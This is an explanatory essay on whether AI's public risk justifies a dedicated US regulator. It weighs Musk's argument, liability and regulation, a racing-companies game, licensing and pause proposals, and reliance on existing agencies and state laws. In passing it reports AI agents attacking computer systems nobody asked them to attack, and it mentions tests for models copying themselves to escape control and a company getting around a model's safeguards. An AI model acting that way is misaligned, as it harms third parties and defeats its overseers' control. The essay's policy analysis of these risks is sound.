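# Does the public risk of AI justify a dedicated regulator?

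## The argument from public risk to a regulator

Governments leave the safety of most products to their makers, general law and the courts, but put a few under a specialised public agency. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food and medicines. The country had no such agency for artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2026, though three bills before Congress dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

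Elon Musk has argued since 2017 that AI should have a regulator. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He helped found OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, and now competes with it through xAI, an AI company that has become part of SpaceX. His argument is two sentences long, and most of the dispute over AI regulators concerns steps it leaves out.

### Musk's argument and its earlier versions

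In April 2023, Musk told Bill Maher on HBO's talk show *Real Time* that aircraft, cars, food and drugs can all endanger the public, and that each has some oversight, "like a referee, essentially", to stop companies from cutting corners. He argued that anyone who agrees that AI is a potential risk to the public should accept that "there should be some regulatory body that oversees what companies are doing" (as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk says there should be 'some sort of regulatory oversight'*).

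Like a referee, a regulator would be independent of the companies and hold them all to the same rules, so a careful company would not lose to one that skips a test or a safeguard and lets someone else carry the risk. In a July 2017 talk to US state governors, transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk explained why AI companies would be tempted to skip such steps. A company that does not build AI expects a competitor to crush it, so every company races, and shareholders ask the cautious ones why they are not going faster. A regulator can tell all of them to slow down at once, so none falls behind. Musk added that agencies usually appear years after a string of disasters and a public outcry, which would be too late for AI.

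Musk wanted the agency to start with a modest task. The government should set it up at once and have it quickly "gain insight", according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*. A few weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call, he said that anything that is a risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", in remarks printed in full by Korosec (2017) in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished insight, which is knowing what the companies are doing, more sharply there from oversight, which is setting rules for them. On this account, a public risk justifies insight straight away, and the government decides on rules once it understands what is going on.

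A body with insight alone is much easier to justify than one with oversight. If the risk turns out to be small, the public will have paid some salaries and the companies will have done some paperwork, whereas a body with oversight may have kept a useful product off the market.

By November 2019 Musk had gone further and wanted a government agency to oversee "anything related to AI", according to Global Government Forum's *Elon Musk urges governments to protect public from AI* (2019). In August 2024 he used the phrase "potential risk to the public" again, this time to endorse SB 1047, a Californian bill. It would have required safety testing from developers who spent more than $100 million on a model, and let the state attorney general sue over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*. In July 2026 he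 preferred to have rival companies review each other's models, with the government as a last resort. His premise has stayed the same for nine years, while his remedy has changed from study to an agency, then to a state law enforced through lawsuits, and then to peer review. This suggests that the premise doesn't determine which remedy to choose, though it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

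### The argument in steps

Musk's words of 2023 come to this:

1. Aircraft, cars, food and drugs can endanger the public, and for each of them a public body stops companies from cutting corners.
2. AI is a potential risk to the public.
3. Therefore a public body should oversee AI companies.

The first step is about what governments do, and the third is about what they ought to do. A general principle has to connect them, and the obvious candidate is that anything that might endanger the public should have a regulator.

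Nobody follows that principle. Ladders were the main source of 161 fatal work injuries in the United States in 2020, according to the University of South Florida. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC (2026), counted an average of 376 children under 15 who drowned in swimming pools and spas each year from 2021 to 2023. These are actual deaths, whereas Musk's premise is only about potential ones. Yet the United States has no federal agency dedicated to ladders, and hardly anyone wants one.

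Consent does not clearly separate AI from everyday risks such as climbing ladders and swimming. AI could harm people who never chose to use it, but nearly 80 percent of the drowned children were under five, and a toddler who falls into a pool has not accepted a risk in any serious sense. Scale is a stronger reason to treat AI differently. A faulty ladder cannot kill thousands of people in an afternoon, and if an AI model could, that might set it apart. The argument would then depend on the size of the risk, and no longer on the mere potential for harm.

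Ladders and pools are regulated too, but by agencies that also cover many other hazards. The CPSC covers pools, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued 2,741 citations to the construction industry for ladder violations in fiscal year 2025. In Musk's conclusion, "some regulatory body" might mean only that some public authority should be responsible for AI, and ladders are no objection to that. If it means that AI should have a body of its own, as the comparison with the FAA suggests and as Musk plainly said in 2019, then ladders and pools show that potential risk is not enough to justify one.

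An argument that does reach the strong conclusion needs more steps:

1. AI is a potential risk to the public.
2. The risk is large enough to act on.
3. Existing law and markets leave a gap, so that companies will take too little care without further rules.
4. A public body can reduce the risk that remains.
5. A dedicated body can do so better than existing agencies or private inspectors.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.
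7. Therefore the government should set up a dedicated regulator.

Only the first of these appears in what Musk told Maher, but a talk show leaves little room for a seven-step argument, and he has addressed most of the others elsewhere. On size, he told the governors that AI threatens the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food never did. This raises the stakes but also weakens the analogy with aircraft, because the more AI differs from them, the less we can infer from the FAA's record about how an AI agency would fare. On the gap, he argues that companies are forced to race.

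Musk also argued against private alternatives. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that companies sometimes bend a government agency to their own interests, known as regulatory capture, but that he thought this was more likely to happen to an industry body, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. On the cost of an agency, he told Rogan that it would not bring the risk to zero and that "the good outweighs the bad", but he gave no estimate to support the second claim. He also did not explain in these remarks why a new agency would do better than existing ones.

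A rough inequality shows how the steps depend on each other. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a disaster and *h* the harm it would do. Let *r* be the share of the expected harm that a dedicated regulator would remove *beyond* what the best alternative would remove, and *c* its extra yearly cost, including the value of useful products that it delays. The regulator is worth having if

*p* × *h* × *r* > *c*.

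Calling a risk "potential" means only that *p* is above zero. In an invented example, a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so a regulator that removed 5 percent of that loss would be worth up to $500 million a year. A large enough danger can therefore justify even a fairly ineffective regulator. But if courts, existing agencies or private inspectors would do as well, or if the regulator could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, *r* is zero and even a very large danger would not justify creating it. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether it needs its own agency.

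### What a regulator does

A regulator has several separate powers. It gathers information, for instance by requiring AI developers to hand over test results and report accidents. It sets standards, such as the safeguards a model must have before release, inspects developers to check that they did what they reported, and punishes violations. It may also require licensing, or approval regulation, under which nobody can sell the product, or in some schemes even build it, until the regulator has judged the tests and given permission.

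The authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act have several of these powers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they can investigate companies, fine them, and order them to correct a fault, attach a warning, or withdraw or recall a system.

Few regulators carry out every regulatory task themselves. OECD's *The governance of sector regulators* reports on 163 regulators of energy, telecommunications, transport and water in 47 countries. Most of them issue or revoke licences and mediate disputes. Many enforce industry and consumer standards, but only a minority issue them on their own. These regulators are an imperfect guide to safety regulation because they spend much of their time on prices and monopolies, but they show that one institution can enforce rules written by another.

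Musk's own examples differ considerably in when the regulator checks a product. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the highway safety agency checks afterwards and can order a recall. Both industries have a referee, but the two systems would affect an AI company very differently, and the argument from public risk does not indicate which one it supports.

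A regulator is *dedicated* to AI if AI is its main task and it can set or enforce binding rules. It may be a separate agency or an office inside a government department. An office that only tests models and publishes the results has insight in Musk's sense but is not a regulator. The FDA is a *sectoral* regulator because it deals with AI only in medicine, for example when it reviews an AI system that reads X-rays.

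### Rules before harm and liability after it

The main alternative to setting rules in advance is liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, which victims enforce through the courts. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes its two basic forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require.

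Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident with harm *h* falls as it spends more. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as low as possible. Under strict liability the company pays both parts of that sum, so a company that minimizes its own costs will take the right amount of care without a regulator setting it.

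This fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company with assets *A* can lose no more than *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and takes too little care. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar disaster with a yearly chance of 1 percent, suppose that a developer worth $50 billion could halve that chance for $1 billion a year. The safeguard would save society an expected $5 billion a year but the developer only $250 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. A rule requiring the safeguard would work regardless of the developer's worth.

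This is probably the best reason to think that the courts leave a gap in dealing with AI, though it applies only to very large harms, not to cases like a chatbot giving one customer bad advice.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, two favour liability and two favour regulation. Developers generally know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Running costs also favour liability, because courts spend money only after harm occurs, while a regulator must check even careful developers. The risk of harm beyond anyone's ability to pay favours regulation, as does the difficulty of tracing an injury to a particular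 model.

Regulation and liability can also be used together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a theoretical model in which regulators get the level of care wrong because they know too little, and companies get it wrong because they may never have to pay in full for the harm they cause. In the model, using both tools generally works better than using either alone. The question for AI is therefore how much a regulator would add to what the courts can do.

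### Who disputes which premise

Supporters of a dedicated regulator have to defend every step of the argument from public risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on their side, mainly argues that self-regulation will probably not protect the public from frontier models, so the government should empower a supervisory authority or require licences.

Some critics deny that the risk is large enough to act on. Maher told Musk that one of them, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, does not see AI as a problem at all. Those who would rely on existing agencies and courts mostly accept that AI can do harm, but doubt that existing oversight leaves much of a gap, or that a new body would fill it better. Advocates of private inspectors agree that there is a gap but doubt that the government can fill it alone. Musk's concern in 2026 was that officials may not understand the models. The law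 professor Stavros Gadinis, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), expects any federal AI agency to answer to the president, and would rather have an independent board write the standards and auditors check that companies meet them. Others grant that a regulator would lower the risk, but object that it would slow progress and favor the large companies that can afford to comply.

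## The case for a dedicated public regulator

Proposals for an AI agency are older than ChatGPT and have become much stricter over time. An early, detailed proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer in 2016 would not have given the agency the power to issue fines.

### From certification to licensing

According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Scherer compared the institutions that might deal with dangerous AI. Legislatures have the best claim to decide what the public wants from AI, but few legislators know the subject. Courts can establish the facts about a product, but only in the case before them and usually after someone is hurt. An agency can hire specialists, keep them on one subject for years, and set standards while a product is still in development.

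He therefore proposed that Congress set the goals in an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and that a new agency review AI systems and certify the safe ones. To encourage developers to seek certification, the courts would apply only limited liability when a certified system caused an accident. The makers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, and a victim could claim the whole loss from any company that had helped design it. Certification would be voluntary and the agency could not punish anyone, so it would be closer to a certifier than a regulator.

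The IEET summary includes two objections to the agency: it might not reach small, scattered developers, and officials can hardly certify AI systems as safe if designers cannot foresee how they will act. The problem of scattered developers is smaller for frontier models, which only a few large companies can afford to build. Unforeseeable behaviour is still a problem for every later proposal.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a much stronger scheme to a US Senate subcommittee. According to testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, he called for an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.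 A developer who skipped the review would not be allowed to go ahead, whereas under Scherer's scheme it would only have to pay more if something went wrong.

### The calls of 2026

Several people took up the idea again in late summer 2026. On September 10, after the resignation of a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna 2026). Developers would need a certificate that they can contain a model, with kill switches and a requirement for human approval of any rewriting. Releasing a model without the certificate would be a crime. By the end of the month, Khanna was also planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

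A day after Khanna's post, the law professor Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for the Obama White House, called for an AI Regulatory Commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) gave his reasons in one sentence, citing current risks and growing public concern. He noted that the United States already has agencies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance, and spent the rest of the post on the commission's design, without settling whether it should license models. Public concern may explain why Congress would act, but it is not evidence of danger. The older agencies show that Congress can build an institution around one kind of problem, but not whether AI needs one. Sunstein's case will mostly persuade readers who already think nobody else is dealing with the risk.

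In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting of AI models before release and a block on any that fail. Developers currently submit their models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates them, and can stop whenever they like. Sexton compares his proposal with the treatment of medicines, nuclear energy and cars, though the comparison with cars is loose, since carmakers certify their own. He would let either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors do the vetting, so he is arguing for approval regulation but not necessarily for a dedicated regulator.

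### Competition rewards cutting corners

Musk's claim that companies are forced to race is easiest to examine as a game between two of them. The numbers here are invented. Each company is about to release a model, and either does its safety work or skips it. The market is worth $20 billion in profit, which the two share equally if they make the same choice. If only one skips the work, its model comes out first and earns $14 billion against the other's $6 billion. The safety work costs $2 billion. Skipping it risks an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, and each company that skips adds $3 billion to the expected losses of both. This leaves the following profits, in billions of dollars:

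| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 11 |
| **A skips it** | A 11, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by being careful too and 11 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by being careful and 4 by skipping. A earns $3 billion more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had been careful. The table also leaves out any harm to the public, which neither company pays for.

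This can happen even if neither company is reckless, and a mutual promise to be careful does not help, because each company gains by breaking it. A referee can change the result with a penalty above $3 billion. With a penalty of $5 billion, a company that skips the work earns $6 billion, compared with $8 billion for doing it, if the other company is careful. If the other company is not careful, skipping the work loses $1 billion, while doing it earns $1 billion. Both companies therefore do the work. If the referee catches only half of the offenders, the penalty has to exceed $6 billion, so the result depends on how well the referee can see what happens inside the companies as well as how hard it can punish them.

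In the game, both companies are better off with the referee, and neither incurs the penalty. This may be one reason why people who run AI companies keep asking for rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such statements are easy to make. In November 2026, two months after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

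A company profits from skipping the work here because the extra sales ($4 billion) and the saved cost ($2 billion) exceed the $3 billion it expects to lose through its own carelessness. If that expected loss were above $6 billion, both companies would do the work without a regulator. Amodei thinks reputation already pushes companies in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes job candidates who chose Anthropic for some safety practice, after which rival companies took an interest in the same practice. He still considers the commercial race to the bottom very real, and he wants legislation.

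A larger gap in the argument is that the referee need not be a dedicated agency. A court or an existing department that imposed the same penalty would have the same effect. An American referee also couldn't easily punish a company in China, which matters if foreign competition is part of the race, as Amodei's condition implies. The game supports binding rules for everyone in the race but doesn't show who should enforce them.

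### Scarce expertise

A regulator that cannot tell good safety work from bad will punish the wrong companies. Few people can test a frontier model competently, and the companies that build the models want to hire them too. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small and wants at least $100 million a year, whoever does the vetting. If the government split a team of this size among a dozen agencies, each would get only a handful of people. The agencies would also repeat each other's work, because a model's ability to help someone design a virus does not depend on whether a bank or a hospital is using it. One good team can test for that ability once and share the results with the agencies.

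Even opponents of a new agency accept part of the case for one. In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, written soon after Altman's testimony, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson grant that collecting technical expertise in one place may have some advantages. But deciding what to do about AI in policing or transport also takes knowledge of those fields, which existing agencies already have.

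Pooling might justify a central laboratory whose results the FDA and other agencies use, but the laboratory would not need power over developers. Supporters of a regulator must also show that there are risks no existing agency could handle even after the laboratory found them.

### Models that belong to no sector

The FDA deals with AI only in medicine, but the same frontier model might answer a hospital's letters, write an airline's software and help a student with homework. Suppose it can also help an amateur break into the control system of a power grid. The agencies that oversee hospitals and airlines are not responsible for this ability, and their rules would not remove it. The developer can reduce it through training and safeguards, so supporters conclude that someone should supervise the developer directly.

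Thierer and Chilson reply that an agency for all AI would regulate the whole economy, because AI is a general form of computation with uses in every industry. They call such a body a "shadow legislator" that would replace Congress and parts of dozens of agencies. The United States has never had a general regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics, and has relied on the courts, consumer protection, competition and rules for particular uses.

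In 2019, Musk asked for an agency to oversee anything related to AI. The objection that AI is too broad a subject for one regulator seems right about that proposal. The agency's officials would have to understand hiring software, music generators and self-driving cars, or copy the work of officials at other agencies who already do.

This objection has much less force against a regulator with a narrow remit. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) uses the FAA as a template for AI regulation, but covers only models above a threshold of computing power and only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on these grounds. Hiring software and music generators would remain under the rules that apply to them now.

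The narrow remit answers R Street's objection by conceding much of it, since existing agencies would keep regulating most AI and the new regulator would oversee only a few large companies. But it relies on computing power as a proxy for danger, so it would miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Sexton would define frontier models by capability as well as by the amount of training, which would cover more dangerous models but require someone to measure capability first.

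### Powers for emergencies

Compensation is a poor remedy for harm that is very large and happens within hours. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, somebody needs the legal power to stop a model before it does harm.

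Sunstein would explicitly authorize his commission to issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". Members of both parties in the House backed Rep. Lieu's "kill switch" bill, which includes fines of up to $20 million a day, according to an article republished by his office.

The US government has already shut down a frontier model without any such law. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and stayed available. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

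He concludes that the White House already has a veto over AI models and that a statute should govern its use, requiring published evidence and equal treatment. This is a good and unusual argument because it should appeal to people who distrust the government. If officials are going to block models anyway, a law can at least limit their reasons for doing so. It is unclear whether a new agency would resist pressure from the president.

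Emergency powers require a standing staff, though not necessarily a new agency, since Congress could give the powers to the Secretary of Commerce. Someone who has tested a model for months can judge a jailbreak better than an official who first hears of the model during the emergency. The arguments from expertise and from emergencies therefore support each other, and together they make a stronger case for a dedicated body than the race between companies does.

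### A pause until the regulator exists

Most supporters of a dedicated regulator would let companies keep building more powerful models while the agency is being set up. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would instead stop advanced AI development until a new federal body has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The body would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

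The department would also enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. A company that violated the bans would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders argues that the heads of the AI companies admit they do not fully understand their products and are losing control of them, so society should not let them go further. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each promised to stop if their models outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

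If Congress and a new agency need three years to write rules, the public normally bears the risk in the meantime. The bill's pause would shift the burden of delay to the companies, so they would want the agency to open as soon as possible. But officials who disliked AI could prolong the pause by writing no rules.

The permanent ban may also cover more than its name suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does, the ban might cover a product already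 on sale.

A regulator alone would be too little for people who believe estimates like the researcher's 10 percent chance of extinction. A very good regulator that cut that chance in half would be worth almost any amount of money, but there would still be a one in twenty chance that everybody dies. No aviation authority would approve an aircraft with those odds. Only stopping AI development would bring the remaining risk close to zero, at least for as long as everyone stopped. In a passage repeated in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 does not help much and that the driver needs to stop the car.

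A licensing agency also needs an adequate technical standard to compare products with. Aviation regulators can set one because engineers know a great deal about what keeps an aircraft in the air. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, the agency has no adequate standard to apply, and a company could follow the best existing practice, receive its licence and still cause a catastrophe. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is roughly the current situation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", and says Amodei has to assume that well-run companies with a moderate amount of caution can make the risk acceptable. Much of the disagreement between those who want a regulator and those who want a pause is over whether that assumption is true.

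### A slower pace

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wants companies to slow down instead. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the advance of frontier models more generally.

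The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and safeguards. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Häggström was less impressed, and wrote that he should have put the new speed at 85 km/h.

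The gap between 14 days and 60 is about what one would expect from the two-company game. A company can exercise a little restraint on its own, but it leaves the rest until a law binds its competitors. The gap reflects only one decision by one company, though, and Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

His best argument for slowing down now is that researchers can finally make good use of the time. He says they could learn little from the weak models of 2023 about how a dangerous AI would behave, but today's models provide so much useful evidence that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sanders could use the same argument for a pause. If a year is that valuable, showing why two or three would not be better requires a separate argument, about China or lost benefits.

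The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's June proposal would have let either a government agency or authorised private organisations evaluate models. Either evaluator would need access to the companies' internal work, because a waiting period applies to models that customers may not have seen yet. An agency that inspected only products on the market could not tell whether a company had waited 60 days.

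## The case for relying on existing agencies, courts and states

Many people who accept that AI can do serious harm still see no need for a new agency. They would leave banks' use of AI to banking supervisors, medical AI to the FDA, and most of the rest to consumer protection law, the courts and the states. In March 2026 the US government largely agreed, except on the role of the states. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. The administration nonetheless forced a frontier model off the market less than three months later.

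### Regulating uses instead of models

The same language model can draft a wedding speech, help a bank reject a mortgage application and suggest a dose of insulin. A bad speech is embarrassing, but a bad mortgage decision may be illegal discrimination, and a wrong dose can kill. A single rule for the model would be too strict for speeches or too lax for insulin. Separate rules can match the harm each use could cause, and agencies that have regulated lending or medicine for decades know what to require.

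Most of the laws these agencies enforce apply whatever tool a company uses. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decision. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. The commission did not need an AI statute to reach a settlement that barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

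A new agency would add a layer of regulation to products that existing agencies already oversee. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays, for example, already has to satisfy the FDA. If it also had to satisfy an AI agency, it might face two reviews and two definitions of an adequate test, and someone would have to settle disagreements between the agencies. Having many regulators also limits the damage from any one mistake. If the FDA is too strict about AI, patients lose out but banks and schools are unaffected, whereas an error by a single AI regulator could affect every industry.

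On this view, existing agencies already do well in most fields, so a dedicated regulator would prevent little extra harm (*r* in the earlier inequality) at a substantial cost. The argument appeals most to people who see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, because agencies would then have years to adapt.

The case for relying on existing agencies, courts and states is weakest for dangers that don't belong to any one use, such as a model's ability to break into a power grid. The White House partly addressed these dangers by asking Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and that they consult the developers. This would give the government insight into the models, in Musk's sense, but not oversight of them.

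### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The FTC probably has the widest reach over AI companies of any existing agency. It can act against deceptive practices, such as a false claim that a product has passed a safety test, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can sometimes act before anyone is hurt.

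The Federal Trade Commission has started to investigate frontier developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). If a consumer protection agency can change how a frontier model is designed, existing law leaves a smaller gap than advocates of a new agency suggest.

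But the commission generally acts on a suspected violation, and it has no general power to make a developer test a model before release. Deception law mainly holds companies to what they have told people, so it does little to constrain a company that makes few promises about safety. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

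Criminal law has a different limit, because it can be hard to apply when no person intended the crime. In his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes he listed cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and they generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, so it is hard to see whom a prosecutor would charge.

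### Three state laws

The states have come closer to regulating frontier models directly. California enacted SB 53 in 2025 and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and the bill was waiting for the governor's signature in June.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three with a federal proposal and finds that they have much in common. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release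 it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state attorney general enforces the law in court. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to report a critical incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
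| **Independent audits** | No | No | Yes |
| **Filings on who owns the developer** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No comparable provision | Yes |

Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that Illinois stands out mainly for its audits. Without an auditor, the state largely depends on what the company chooses to write. A developer can comply with the law by adopting an undemanding safety plan and following it.

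The penalties are also small. In the two-company game, only a penalty above $3 billion changed a company's behavior. The game's numbers were invented, but the highest state penalty is $3 million, and even several violations at once would cost a large developer little. The laws probably work better as a source of information than as a deterrent. None of them requires state approval before a company releases a model.

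New York has gone further than the other two in one respect. It gave responsibility for its law to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules. The office is a small dedicated regulator, so relying on the states doesn't necessarily avoid creating one. The law takes effect only in January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet.

### Who may regulate the development of models

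In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control their own use of AI. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a direct follow-up to a December 2025 executive order that called for national AI legislation. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

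Congress has overridden state law on new technologies many times. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found three main purposes: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from effectively imposing its rules on the others, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. All three apply to frontier models. A developer can hardly train one model for California and another for Illinois, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for everyone. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that AI is so central to national security and foreign relations that Congress, not the states, has to control it.

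The harder question is what would replace state AI laws if Congress preempted them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the moratorium unprecedented because it would have removed a very broad category of state law and put nothing in its place. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) argues that preemption is not an amnesty, because companies would still answer to federal regulators, the courts and Congress. That argument is good for fraud or discrimination, which federal agencies already police, but poor for the development of frontier models, which no federal regulator oversees.

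The March framework has the same problem. It would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and it advises Congress not to create a federal body to write such rules. It might also narrow the role of the courts, because states could not "penalize" developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The case for relying on agencies, courts and states is much weaker if states and courts cannot act. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 is easier to defend, since it would override state laws on model development for only three years and impose federal duties on developers during that time.

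### Vetting without a regulator

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration began to worry about what such models could do. On June 2 Trump signed the order mentioned above. He told the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

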